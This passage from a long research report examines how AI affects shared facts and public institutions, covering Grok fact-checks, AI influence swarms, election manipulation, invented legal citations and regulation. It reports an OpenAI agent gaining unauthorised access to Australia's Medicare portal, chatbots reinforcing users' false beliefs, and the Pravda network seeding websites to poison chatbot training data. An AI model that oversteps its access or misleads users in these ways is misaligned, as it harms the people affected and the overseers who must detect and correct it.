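Opus came within one severity level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Because severe cases are rare, even a small error rate can distort the count. If, for illustration, Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about 750 of the 1,140. The method also misses cases, because the first filter lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people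 who act on bad advice may never return to tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures for actualised harm as a probable lower bound.

Opus could not check users' claims against anything outside the transcript, either, and some users who say a neighbour is harassing them are right. The study also had no comparison group. Some of these users would have found the same encouragement on an internet forum, and others may have learned true things from Claude that they would otherwise have missed. The logs show that chatbots sometimes strengthen false beliefs without anyone intending it, but not whether people who use chatbots end up better or worse informed overall.

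### Asking Grok in public

On the social media platform X, anyone can publicly ask an AI about a claim by replying to a post, tagging Grok (a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI) and asking "is this true?" Perplexity, a rival AI company, runs a similar account. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to count every English-language request of this kind between February and September 2025. Their first version, from February 2026, reported 1,671,841 requests. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a revised count of 1,555,275.

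The revision also changed the finding on accuracy. In the first version, Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's replies agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, well below the fact-checkers' 64 per cent agreement with one another. In the revised version, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. The model Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time.

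In the newer figures, Grok agreed with fact-checkers nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The first version had already found that copies of Grok which researchers queried directly, rather than through X, did about as well as people. Grok's agreement rate was 57.9 per cent, but the professionals themselves disagreed on about two posts in five, so Grok was not necessarily wrong about the other 42 per cent. Neither Grok nor the fact-checkers are a settled authority on such posts.

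Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Despite this difference in users, both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

The two bots agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6 per cent, one called the claim true and the other called it false. On the remaining third, they differed less sharply. More recently, Wack and Warren gave Perplexity's model a sample of posts that Grok had judged true or false in early 2026. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. Because the sample included only posts on which Grok had given a clear verdict, this result does not prove that the bots have converged, but it is evidence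 against the idea that they present two separate realities.

People's reactions to an AI's answers may be more partisan than the answers themselves. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which AI had given a verdict, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's verdicts but not to Perplexity's. A reference point shared by both parties needs a reputation for fairness as well as correct answers, and an AI can lose that reputation if its owner is famous and politically active.

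### Many private answers

Grok's replies are public, but too few people read them to create common knowledge. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages from March to May 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes. About 77 per cent of users in the sample asked Grok only one question. Requests to verify a claim made up 18 per cent of the exchanges, and general requests for information made up 37 per cent. The rest included jokes, arguments and pictures.

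In Community Notes, X's other checking system, volunteers write corrections to posts. X displays a correction under the post for every reader once volunteers who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that the median helpful note took 21 hours to appear, while Grok typically replied within three minutes of a request. Fewer than 5 per cent of the posts that people had asked Grok about received any note, and X displayed only about a fifth of the notes that volunteers wrote.

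A user who doubts a report of a bank failure can get a quick answer from Grok, but she has little reason to think the bank's other customers have seen it. Everyone could see a Community Note, but it would probably appear a day late, if at all.

X's rules also prevent volunteers from displaying a note that confirms a true post. Wack and Warren examined 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and found that, where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 per cent of the questioned posts to be true. If those verdicts are roughly right, people doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones, and Grok is confirming true posts when the volunteers cannot. Most of the answered requests were about whether a plain statement was correct, and only about 5 per cent were about whether a picture or video was authentic. Grok named or linked to a source in only 30 per cent of its answers,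 so most users had to trust it or check for themselves.

Both bots have been least reliable during breaking news, when people most need a common account. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found inaccurate and conflicting answers. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that Grok placed the same AI-generated scene of an airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran in different answers. During the same war, Grok and Perplexity both confirmed a false rumour that China had sent military cargo planes to Iran, so a user who checked one against the other would not have caught the error.

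The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, the British charity Full Fact began asking Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT about the claims it was checking, just before publishing its own articles. It found multiple errors, including footage that models misidentified as coming from Iran or Israel. Fact-checkers choose claims that are new and disputed, so this test is harder than the questions most people ask.

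### When the company changes the answers

Grok's answers also depend on instructions that xAI can rewrite at any time. In February 2025, users discovered that the instructions told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had not asked about it. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", and Musk has promoted the claim that South Africa's leaders were encouraging such a genocide, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

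In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. The company deleted the instruction and apologised.

Nobody has shown that Musk ordered the changes in February or May. AFP reported that Grok named him as the likely culprit, but a chatbot has no inside information about who edited its instructions. The cases show that a few lines of text can change what an AI tells millions of people the same day, and that an ordinary employee may be able to write them.

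Users noticed all three changes quickly because the results were so strange. A subtler edit, such as a new list of news outlets to treat as reliable, could influence thousands of verdicts without producing one strange enough to attract attention. Outsiders would have a good chance of noticing only if they asked the same questions every week and compared the answers.

### Manufacturing agreement

Outsiders can also try to change what people believe by imitating those around them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms.

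Suppose somebody uses AI agents to make people in a country believe that most of their fellow citizens oppose a new vaccine. The agents first identify online communities and what each cares about. They then join a parents' group, a football forum and a church page, and spend months chatting about school lunches and last Saturday's match. When the campaign begins, each agent expresses doubts in the style of its own group, and other agents like the post or describe a similar worry. A mother who reads both the parents' group and the church page sees the same opinion from people who seem to have nothing in common. She concludes that the opinion is widespread, and may repeat it herself. The agents record which wording worked and use it elsewhere.

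People sensibly treat agreement among independent people as good evidence, as in Condorcet's theorem. This method exploits that habit by having one operator pose as thousands of people. An operator could also divide people by giving each community a different false story. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome exposure, since people who learn that many accounts are fake may begin to suspect genuine ones.

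Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional, and several things could limit them. People may move to smaller groups where they know one another, or rely more on established news outlets. Platforms lose money if users leave in disgust. Earlier campaigns with human operators also achieved little that researchers could measure. They cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation which found that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI would make such an operation cheaper and more convincing, but the operation would still have to find an audience.

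A follow-up, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), says there is currently "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. It predicts that teams of people and AI will come first. The people would supply local knowledge, strategy and trusted accounts, and the AI would translate, vary the messages and maintain the fake identities.

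### The campaigns on record

The campaigns that investigators documented in 2025 and 2026 look much more like those teams than like swarms. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes a campaign by a Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516. Its videos typically use real actors whose faces AI has replaced. In October 2026, a new account with few followers posted two fake videos making accusations against a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. Fifteen suspected bots shared the post at once. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos, and it got roughly 857,000 views within a day.

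The three large accounts seem to have mattered most. All three had spread Storm-1516 material before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. AI made the forgery cheaper to produce, but the operation still relied on people who already had an audience. By the next evening, X had suspended the original account and one of the three, and the other two had deleted their posts. The view count does not measure how many viewers believed the video.

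Another long-running Russian operation, Doppelgänger, targeted American, Israeli and French audiences in early October 2026. It used more than 50 fake personas and over 1,000 bots to publish more than 150,000 posts on X, according to the security company Alethea, cited in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. CNA also describes an Iranian campaign, uncovered by OpenAI, that had published about 100 articles under invented writers' names since July 2025. Three Chinese networks that CNA describes attracted attention mostly from their own accounts.

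These operations have some features of a swarm, including invented identities and coordination. The published accounts contain no evidence that agents stayed active in communities for months or adjusted their strategy without human direction. This may be partly because investigators find bots by looking for accounts that behave too much alike, and a good swarm would avoid that. The accounts are therefore better evidence of what was common in 2025 than of what a skilled operator could hide in 2027.

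Some campaigns may now be writing for AI systems instead of people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. They infer that the sites are mainly meant for the software that gathers text for training chatbots. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports tests by the monitoring company NewsGuard in which ten leading chatbots were prone to repeat falsehoods, including Russian ones. Contaminated training data could explain this result, but chatbots can also pick up false stories from ordinary web searches.

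### Romania's annulled vote

Online manipulation had its most dramatic electoral consequence in Romania. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had placed far behind, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared campaign funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI.

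The court relied heavily on intelligence documents that the president had declassified days earlier. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became active shortly before the vote. They also described a businessman who had paid users to promote Georgescu, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. This was good evidence of a coordinated and probably illegal campaign.

The documents were weaker evidence about who was behind the campaign. They compared its methods with Russian operations elsewhere but included no public proof that Moscow had directed it. Romanian journalists then reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

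The documents also did not show that AI had been decisive, or how many votes the campaign had changed. Many Romanians were angry with the established parties and may have supported Georgescu anyway. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

Romania reran the election in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred, and Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won. The country could still stop and repeat a vote it considered corrupt. But it did so without evidence accepted by both sides, and Georgescu's supporters had reason to see this response as the real manipulation. That dispute may have harmed shared reality as much as the TikTok campaign did.

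### From the quiet of 2024 to the American midterms

AI fakes had little visible effect on most other elections in 2024. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the expected flood of AI misinformation in the American presidential race never came. Some people clearly tried, as with a robocall in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice, but the most successful falsehoods used ordinary text, old video and pictures out of context. AI images illustrated Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, a rumour that was already spreading without them.

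Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Such reviews show what kinds of fakes circulated, but they did not measure the effect on votes. The experts also partly credited new laws and company rules, so 2024 may have been quiet partly because of the alarm that came before it.

By 2026, political campaigns were using AI openly and on a far larger scale than before. According to CNA, spending on AI-made or AI-altered advertisements was about $50,000 in 2024. By late May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had identified at least $19.7 million of such spending. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total at just under $80 million by 4 September, for at least 164 advertisements. By the last weekend before the vote on 3 November, the total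 had passed $187 million, for nearly 300 advertisements. The project finds these advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing, so it certainly misses some.

Many of the advertisements showed real candidates doing things they had never done. One showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon, and another showed the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Only about a quarter of the advertisements disclosed their use of AI, according to an earlier Wesleyan count cited in the Jewish Exponent editorial *When Seeing Isn't Believing*.

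Talarico and El-Sayed both won. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists suggested that the advertisements were too absurd to persuade. One voter in Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but could not recall anything else about them.

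These results show that AI advertising does not guarantee victory, but they provide little evidence about smaller effects. Democrats won by a landslide that many polls had predicted, and some Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show an advertisement in some randomly chosen areas and not in others. A Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 viewers will not be able to tell AI advertisements from real footage. If he is right, the failure of obvious fakes in 2026 will be weak evidence about how well convincing ones would work.

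Foreign campaigns also made little visible difference. CNA, citing reports in the New York Times and Politico, says foreign activity did not surge around election day as expected, and that there was no sign of hacked voting systems or altered counts. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, cautioned that some operations may come to light much later.

The United States had fewer officials looking for foreign influence campaigns. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reports that the Trump administration had scaled back its work against foreign disinformation, and *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up election teams, but Meta and other social media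 companies had cut their platform safety staff. Much of what the public knows about the foreign campaigns of 2026 therefore comes from private research firms and from companies whose products the campaigns used. Those companies decide which cases to publish and how much data outside researchers can see.

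## Evidence from courts, governments and other public institutions

Courts, regulators and elected governments might still establish the facts and act on them if AI harmed only public debate. The third step in the argument is the claim that AI weakens these institutions too. Documented cases now allow a partial test of that claim, although they overrepresent failures that somebody caught.

### How AI might destroy institutions

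Hartzog and Silbey, two law professors at Boston University, make the broadest version of the claim. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". It defines an institution as the shared norms and expectations that govern a field such as medicine, law or education. Organisations such as hospitals, courts and schools put those norms into practice. In journalism, for example, reporters are expected to check claims and editors to print corrections, and a newspaper is an organisation that puts those norms into practice. An organisation can therefore keep its offices and budget after its staff have stopped following the norms that made people trust it.

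Hartzog and Silbey argue that institutions survive because they can change without losing public acceptance. People hold defined roles, so everyone can tell who made a decision and who may overrule it. Newcomers learn from experienced colleagues, and members can object to a rule that works badly. In their view, AI damages all of this in three ways.

AI erodes expertise, because people lose skills they no longer use. A benefits officer who lets an AI assess claims gets less practice at assessing them, and has less to teach her successor. Hartzog and Silbey think this happens whether or not the AI is accurate. If it is usually right, the staff become less skilled and their employer values them less, and if it is often wrong, they spend their time finding and fixing its mistakes.

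AI also hides the choices that go into decisions. When an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, it applies somebody's judgement about which care is worth paying for, but the patient sees only the refusal, so she cannot argue that the rule behind it is unfair. Automation also removes people who might refuse to go along with a decision. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on.

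The paper's final argument is that AI isolates people, because colleagues who consult a chatbot instead of one another get less practice at handling disagreement. It cites a study of "workslop", AI-produced work that makes no sense or creates more work for whoever receives it. Of those who had received it, 54 per cent thought the sender less creative and 42 per cent less trustworthy. This is evidence that careless use of AI annoys colleagues, but annoyance alone is unlikely to destroy a profession.

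Other scholars have proposed rules for using AI safely in public administration, such as keeping a human accountable for each decision and ensuring that staff can check the system. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save time and money will not follow such rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who admires their paper, suggests in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that its title should say "Generative AI", because the argument concerns current approaches, not all possible ones. But Hartzog and Silbey also include facial recognition and automated content moderation, so his title would be too narrow.

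### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, says in the abstract of his reply to Hartzog and Silbey that they seem to compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as these ought to work (reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*). Real courts are slow and expensive, and many people go through them without a lawyer. For someone who cannot afford one, the alternative to flawed advice from an AI may be no advice at all.

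The argument may also be too broad, because almost every tool an institution adopts replaces a skill, hides a rule or makes some conversation unnecessary. Lawyers rely on searchable databases instead of remembering cases, and tax offices apply formulas that few taxpayers could explain. If such changes were enough to destroy an institution, law and public administration would have collapsed long ago. Paul Horwitz, reviewing the paper for Jotwell in 2026, considers a similar objection about newspapers, which survived the move from typewriters to computers. He accepts the point but thinks it understates the value of the paper, whose main contribution is the question of how AI affects the roles and norms that give an institution its purpose.

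Hartzog and Silbey could answer that a database replaced one task, while AI can replace judgement in most of an organisation's work at once. That would be a good reason to worry about heavy delegation, but it would not support their stronger claim that AI harms institutions even when people use it as well as possible. One of their own footnotes describes a successful adaptation. When companies offered law schools cheap access to legal databases in return for training students on them, universities built free public databases instead.

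Horwitz also points out that people were losing their commitment to institutional roles before generative AI arrived. He compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house that is already burning. In his reading, Perlman wants an ordinary weighing of benefits and drawbacks, while Hartzog and Silbey want precautions suited to a catastrophic and irreversible threat. Their case for precaution therefore depends on showing that institutions could not recover, but they write much more about how institutions decline.

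### Too weak to govern or too strong to check

Bullock, Hammond and Krier worry in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that AI could leave a state too weak or too strong. They build on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state can enforce laws and provide services, and society can restrain the state. A state outside the corridor is either an "absent Leviathan", too weak to keep order or protect rights, or a "despotic Leviathan", which nobody can restrain. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives Acemoglu and Robinson's examples, which include the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an absent state, China and Iran as despotic states, and Britain and the United States as inside the corridor.

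The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power. A government that builds an effective tax office can also use it against opponents, so citizens need stronger courts and parliaments to control it. New technology can upset the balance by helping one side more than the other.

AI could make a state too strong by making its laws easy to enforce. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook minor breaches. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled driving software that rolled through stop signs, which human drivers often do at empty junctions without punishment. AI that watched every street camera could enforce such rules against people just as strictly. It could also replace officials who use discretion, so that the few people who control the system make decisions that thousands used to make. This is one way a ruler could stop needing officials' cooperation, as in the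 gradual disempowerment argument.

A state could also become too weak to enforce its laws if companies, criminals and ordinary citizens adopted AI faster than public agencies did. Some users could create false identities or financial structures too complicated for an inspector to follow. Even honest users might have so many AI agents acting for them that regulators could not keep up.

Bullock and colleagues do not think either outcome is inevitable. They hope better AI could make government fairer, for instance by examining rich people's complicated tax returns, which simple automated systems cannot handle. But they also describe a tax department that used a model to detect fraudulent firms. Inspections confirmed that firms the model had flagged did not exist, yet the better detection achieved little because the department had no clear process for acting on it and responded slowly and inconsistently.

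The argument is hard to test because it predicts that states will become either too strong or too weak, so almost any bad news about government seems to support it. A state may also be both at once, if it can watch its citizens closely but cannot make a foreign technology company answer a question. Bullock and colleagues write mainly about AGI, so cases involving current AI are early evidence at best.

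### Bad performance and lost self-correction

An institution can work very badly and still be able to correct itself. Hartzog and Silbey mention a Dutch scandal in which the state falsely accused some 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. Many fell into debt, and journalists, lawyers and members of parliament took years to expose what had happened. But the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021 and the state began to pay compensation, though far too late for many families.

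An institution can no longer correct itself if nobody can find its serious errors, or if those who find them cannot get anything changed. This is the condition that matters for a permanent catastrophe. Evidence that AI causes more errors establishes this condition only if the errors also disable the people and procedures that would correct them.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two New York lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In 2025, the High Court in London heard a claim for about £89 million in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned lawyers that they could face contempt proceedings for citing fake cases. By the end of that year, the legal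 researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred decisions around the world in which courts had dealt with material invented by AI.

Some errors have also got past judges. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge issued an order that relied on two non-existent cases. The state's Court of Appeals noticed in 2025, threw out the order and fined the lawyer responsible $2,500. Later that year, two federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to help draft rulings that the judges had withdrawn because of errors.

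These cases support the claim that AI can damage expertise, since trained lawyers and court staff failed to carry out one of the most basic checks in their profession. But they also show courts correcting themselves. Lawyers have a strong motive to check their opponents' sources and can usually find out from a legal database whether a case exists, and higher courts can reverse decisions. Fines have made the problem widely known but have not stopped it.

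The protection is weaker where one of these conditions is missing. Nobody may check the sources in an unopposed case, and an AI's subtle misdescription of a real judgment is harder to spot than an invented judgment. Courts could also fall years behind, even if judges catch every false citation. If checking a citation takes ten minutes, checking 45 takes seven and a half hours, while an AI can produce them in seconds. But many of the people in Charlotin's list had no lawyer, so Perlman's question applies to them. Without AI, some would still have filed a hopeless document, and others might have filed nothing.

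### A government report with invented sources

In 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or break other rules. The department had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that the review credited one of his colleagues with a book she had never written. The review also contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

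In a corrected version that October, Deloitte reduced the number of references from 141 to 127 and disclosed that it had used a language model. It also repaid part of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed. If so, the invented references had done little to support those findings.

The department accepted and published the review without noticing the errors, which is a failure of expertise. An outsider who happened to know one of the supposed authors pointed them out. This was possible because the department had published the references along with the review. An internal report with the same faults might have gone straight to a minister, who would have had little reason to doubt it.

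### Comments from people who had not sent them

Public consultations are easier to overwhelm than courts, because anyone can take part and nobody has to prove who they are. In June 2025, the agency that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles was considering rules to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the agency had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, submitted through a campaigning platform that advertises its use of AI. When staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency. The agency's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

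Three denials do not show that most of the comments were false, and nobody knows whether the comments decided the vote. The rules also had opponents in business and local government, and many residents worried about the cost of new appliances. A consultation is supposed to collect reasons and information, so 20,000 copies of one argument should count as one, but board members may have treated the number of comments as a measure of public anger, as politicians often do.

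An agency can defend itself against false comments without reading every comment. If it contacted 200 randomly chosen senders and they all replied, it could estimate the share of false comments to within about 7 percentage points. But most people don't answer such messages. Requiring proof of identity would solve that problem but would put off some genuine participants. The agency in this case could still reconsider its rules, so the episode shows that its procedure was weak, not that it had lost control of its decisions.

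The political scientist David Altman is more worried about ballot initiatives, in which citizens propose a law and vote on it. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI drafts a law for mass deportations, finds sympathetic voters, organises signature collection within days and floods online forums with invented supporters. The law passes with 58 per cent of the vote. Altman thinks ballot initiatives normally relieve discontent, but that AI could make them a source of instability.

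The scenario is fictional, and some of Altman's evidence for current interference is weak. He says the 2016 Brexit vote and Chile's 2022 constitutional vote had similar dynamics to recent AI-driven campaigns, but both votes took place before ChatGPT was released. He argues more convincingly that AI reduces the effort of drafting a law and gathering signatures, which has limited how many initiatives reach the ballot. But officials can still check signatures against the electoral register, and a court can review the law afterwards.

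### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had begun as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. Rama promised that it would make public tenders completely free of corruption, which is a serious problem in Albania and an obstacle to its joining the European Union.

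Diella's title of minister was largely symbolic, because a presidential decree made Rama legally responsible for creating and running it. Voters and members of parliament could therefore still hold a person to account. The appointment still seems to fit Hartzog and Silbey's fear that AI hides who makes decisions. A company that loses a tender needs to know why, and members of parliament need someone to question. Diella cannot resign or go to prison, and at first the government gave no details of how people would supervise it.

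The first serious test concerned the people behind Diella. In December 2025, the head of the state agency that had developed it and her deputy were under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The allegations did not involve decisions by the AI. The case shows that software meant to remove corruption still depends on the people who build it, choose its data and can change its instructions. It also shows that Albania's prosecutors could investigate a politically prominent agency. If the government had put the agency beyond investigation because its software was supposedly incorruptible, Albania would have been closer to the despotic side of the corridor.

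### Who knew about the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that show who knew about the breach and when.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
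| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past activity |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for security tips |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff see the email |
| 14 September | They begin to check whether the report is right |
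| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials find out |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal seems to have gone unnoticed for about 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before the Australian government did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling the government, and that this had been a mistake. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why government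 systems had missed the breach.

Perlman's question is useful here too, because Services Australia had a poor record before any AI agent was involved. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* examined 165 data breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator between 2018 and 2025, and found that it had known about 117 of them for at least 50 days before reporting them. OpenAI's delay was therefore not unusually long by the agency's standards. But its consequences were different, because OpenAI knew about a weakness that others could still have used and that the agency could not close without a warning.

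The audit is also evidence of how well the agency corrects itself. An internal review had already criticised its slow handling of breaches in 2023, and the agency said within weeks that it had dealt with the recommendations, but the problem continued. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, the agency handled only 27 per cent of confirmed breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, although its performance improved afterwards. It accepted four of the auditors' five recommendations to it in full, and the fifth in principle. The agency is working badly, because it changed little after the first criticism and improved only somewhat after more, but outsiders can still influence it.

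Once they knew, Australian authorities set up a task force, questioned OpenAI in public on 6 October and released the documents at a senator's request. OpenAI promised to notify those affected immediately in future, even if it did not yet understand what had happened. When one of its agents later breached a system in New South Wales, OpenAI told the state government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

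Even so, this is the most worrying of the cases, because the state's ability to correct the error depended on the company that caused it. In the court cases, an opponent could look up a citation without asking whoever wrote the brief. Here, OpenAI had the records of what its agent had done and decided when to share them. A legal duty to report would reduce that dependence. Information Age reports that the government is considering one and that OpenAI would welcome it. But a company can report only what it has noticed, so agencies would also need to get better at detecting intrusions themselves.

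### AI that helps people agree

AI can also make it easier for a large group to reach a decision. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments in *Science* on an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, involving 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote down their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted several statements that the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them, and selected the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticised that statement, and the AI revised it.

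Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The AI's revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms rather than simply repeating the majority's view. These results are evidence against the claim that AI inevitably isolates people. But the system did not check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false. The participants also had no power to make law, so the experiments show that AI can help people agree, but not that a state can act on the result.

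In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to discuss false information online, including fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes of well-known people. It chose about 450 volunteers to reflect the population, and they met online in groups of about ten, moderated by software. They strongly supported making platforms take more responsibility for advertisements. A few months later, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements.

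Taiwan noticed that AI was contributing to fraudulent advertising, consulted its citizens and acted within months. The consultation software was probably only part of the reason this worked. Few people defend fraudulent advertising, and Taiwan already had years of experience with online consultation. The same method might achieve much less on an issue such as immigration, where people disagree about what they want.

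### Legal powers and voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The accord shows that a government can bring rival companies together to make the same public promise. This helps somewhat with coordination, because each company now knows that the others have made the promise and that everyone knows it. But each also needs to know whether the others are keeping it. An honest auditor could help, though a company that ignored the auditor would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. The accord is therefore evidence that the American government can persuade companies while they are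 willing to cooperate, but not that it could stop one that refused.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information, test a model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

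The EU's AI rules showed that 27 countries could agree on binding law for a technology that was still changing quickly. This counts against the view that AI has already left states too weak to govern. But a regulator also needs staff who can understand a model, and governments willing to support it in a dispute with a powerful foreign company. The best evidence that the Commission has both would be if it forced a developer to change or withdraw a model.

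The law generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that breached Australia's Medicare portal was unreleased. If a similar model broke into a European health system during testing, the Commission might have to rely on other laws or on the developer's willingness to report the breach.

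## What surveys show about trust, common facts and expert concern

Trust in news is at its lowest level in more than a decade of international surveys, but most of the long declines in trust and the best-known disputes between political parties over facts began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No long-running international survey measures shared reality directly, so researchers have to infer it from questions about whom people trust and what they believe. The answers to these questions do not always change in the same direction.

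### Trust in news

The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, based its *Digital News Report* on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In the survey, 37 per cent thought they could trust most news most of the time. The University of Oxford reports that trust fell in 29 of the markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, and that the overall figure is the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015.

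The drop is smaller over a longer period. The institute's figure was 38 per cent in early 2020, rose to 44 per cent during the pandemic, then fell to 40 per cent by 2023 and stayed there until 2025. The 2026 figure is three points lower than a year earlier but only one point lower than just before the pandemic, though the institute has added countries since then. Its press release, *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026), describes "marked volatility" in many of its long-running measures, so a fall in a single year may not last.

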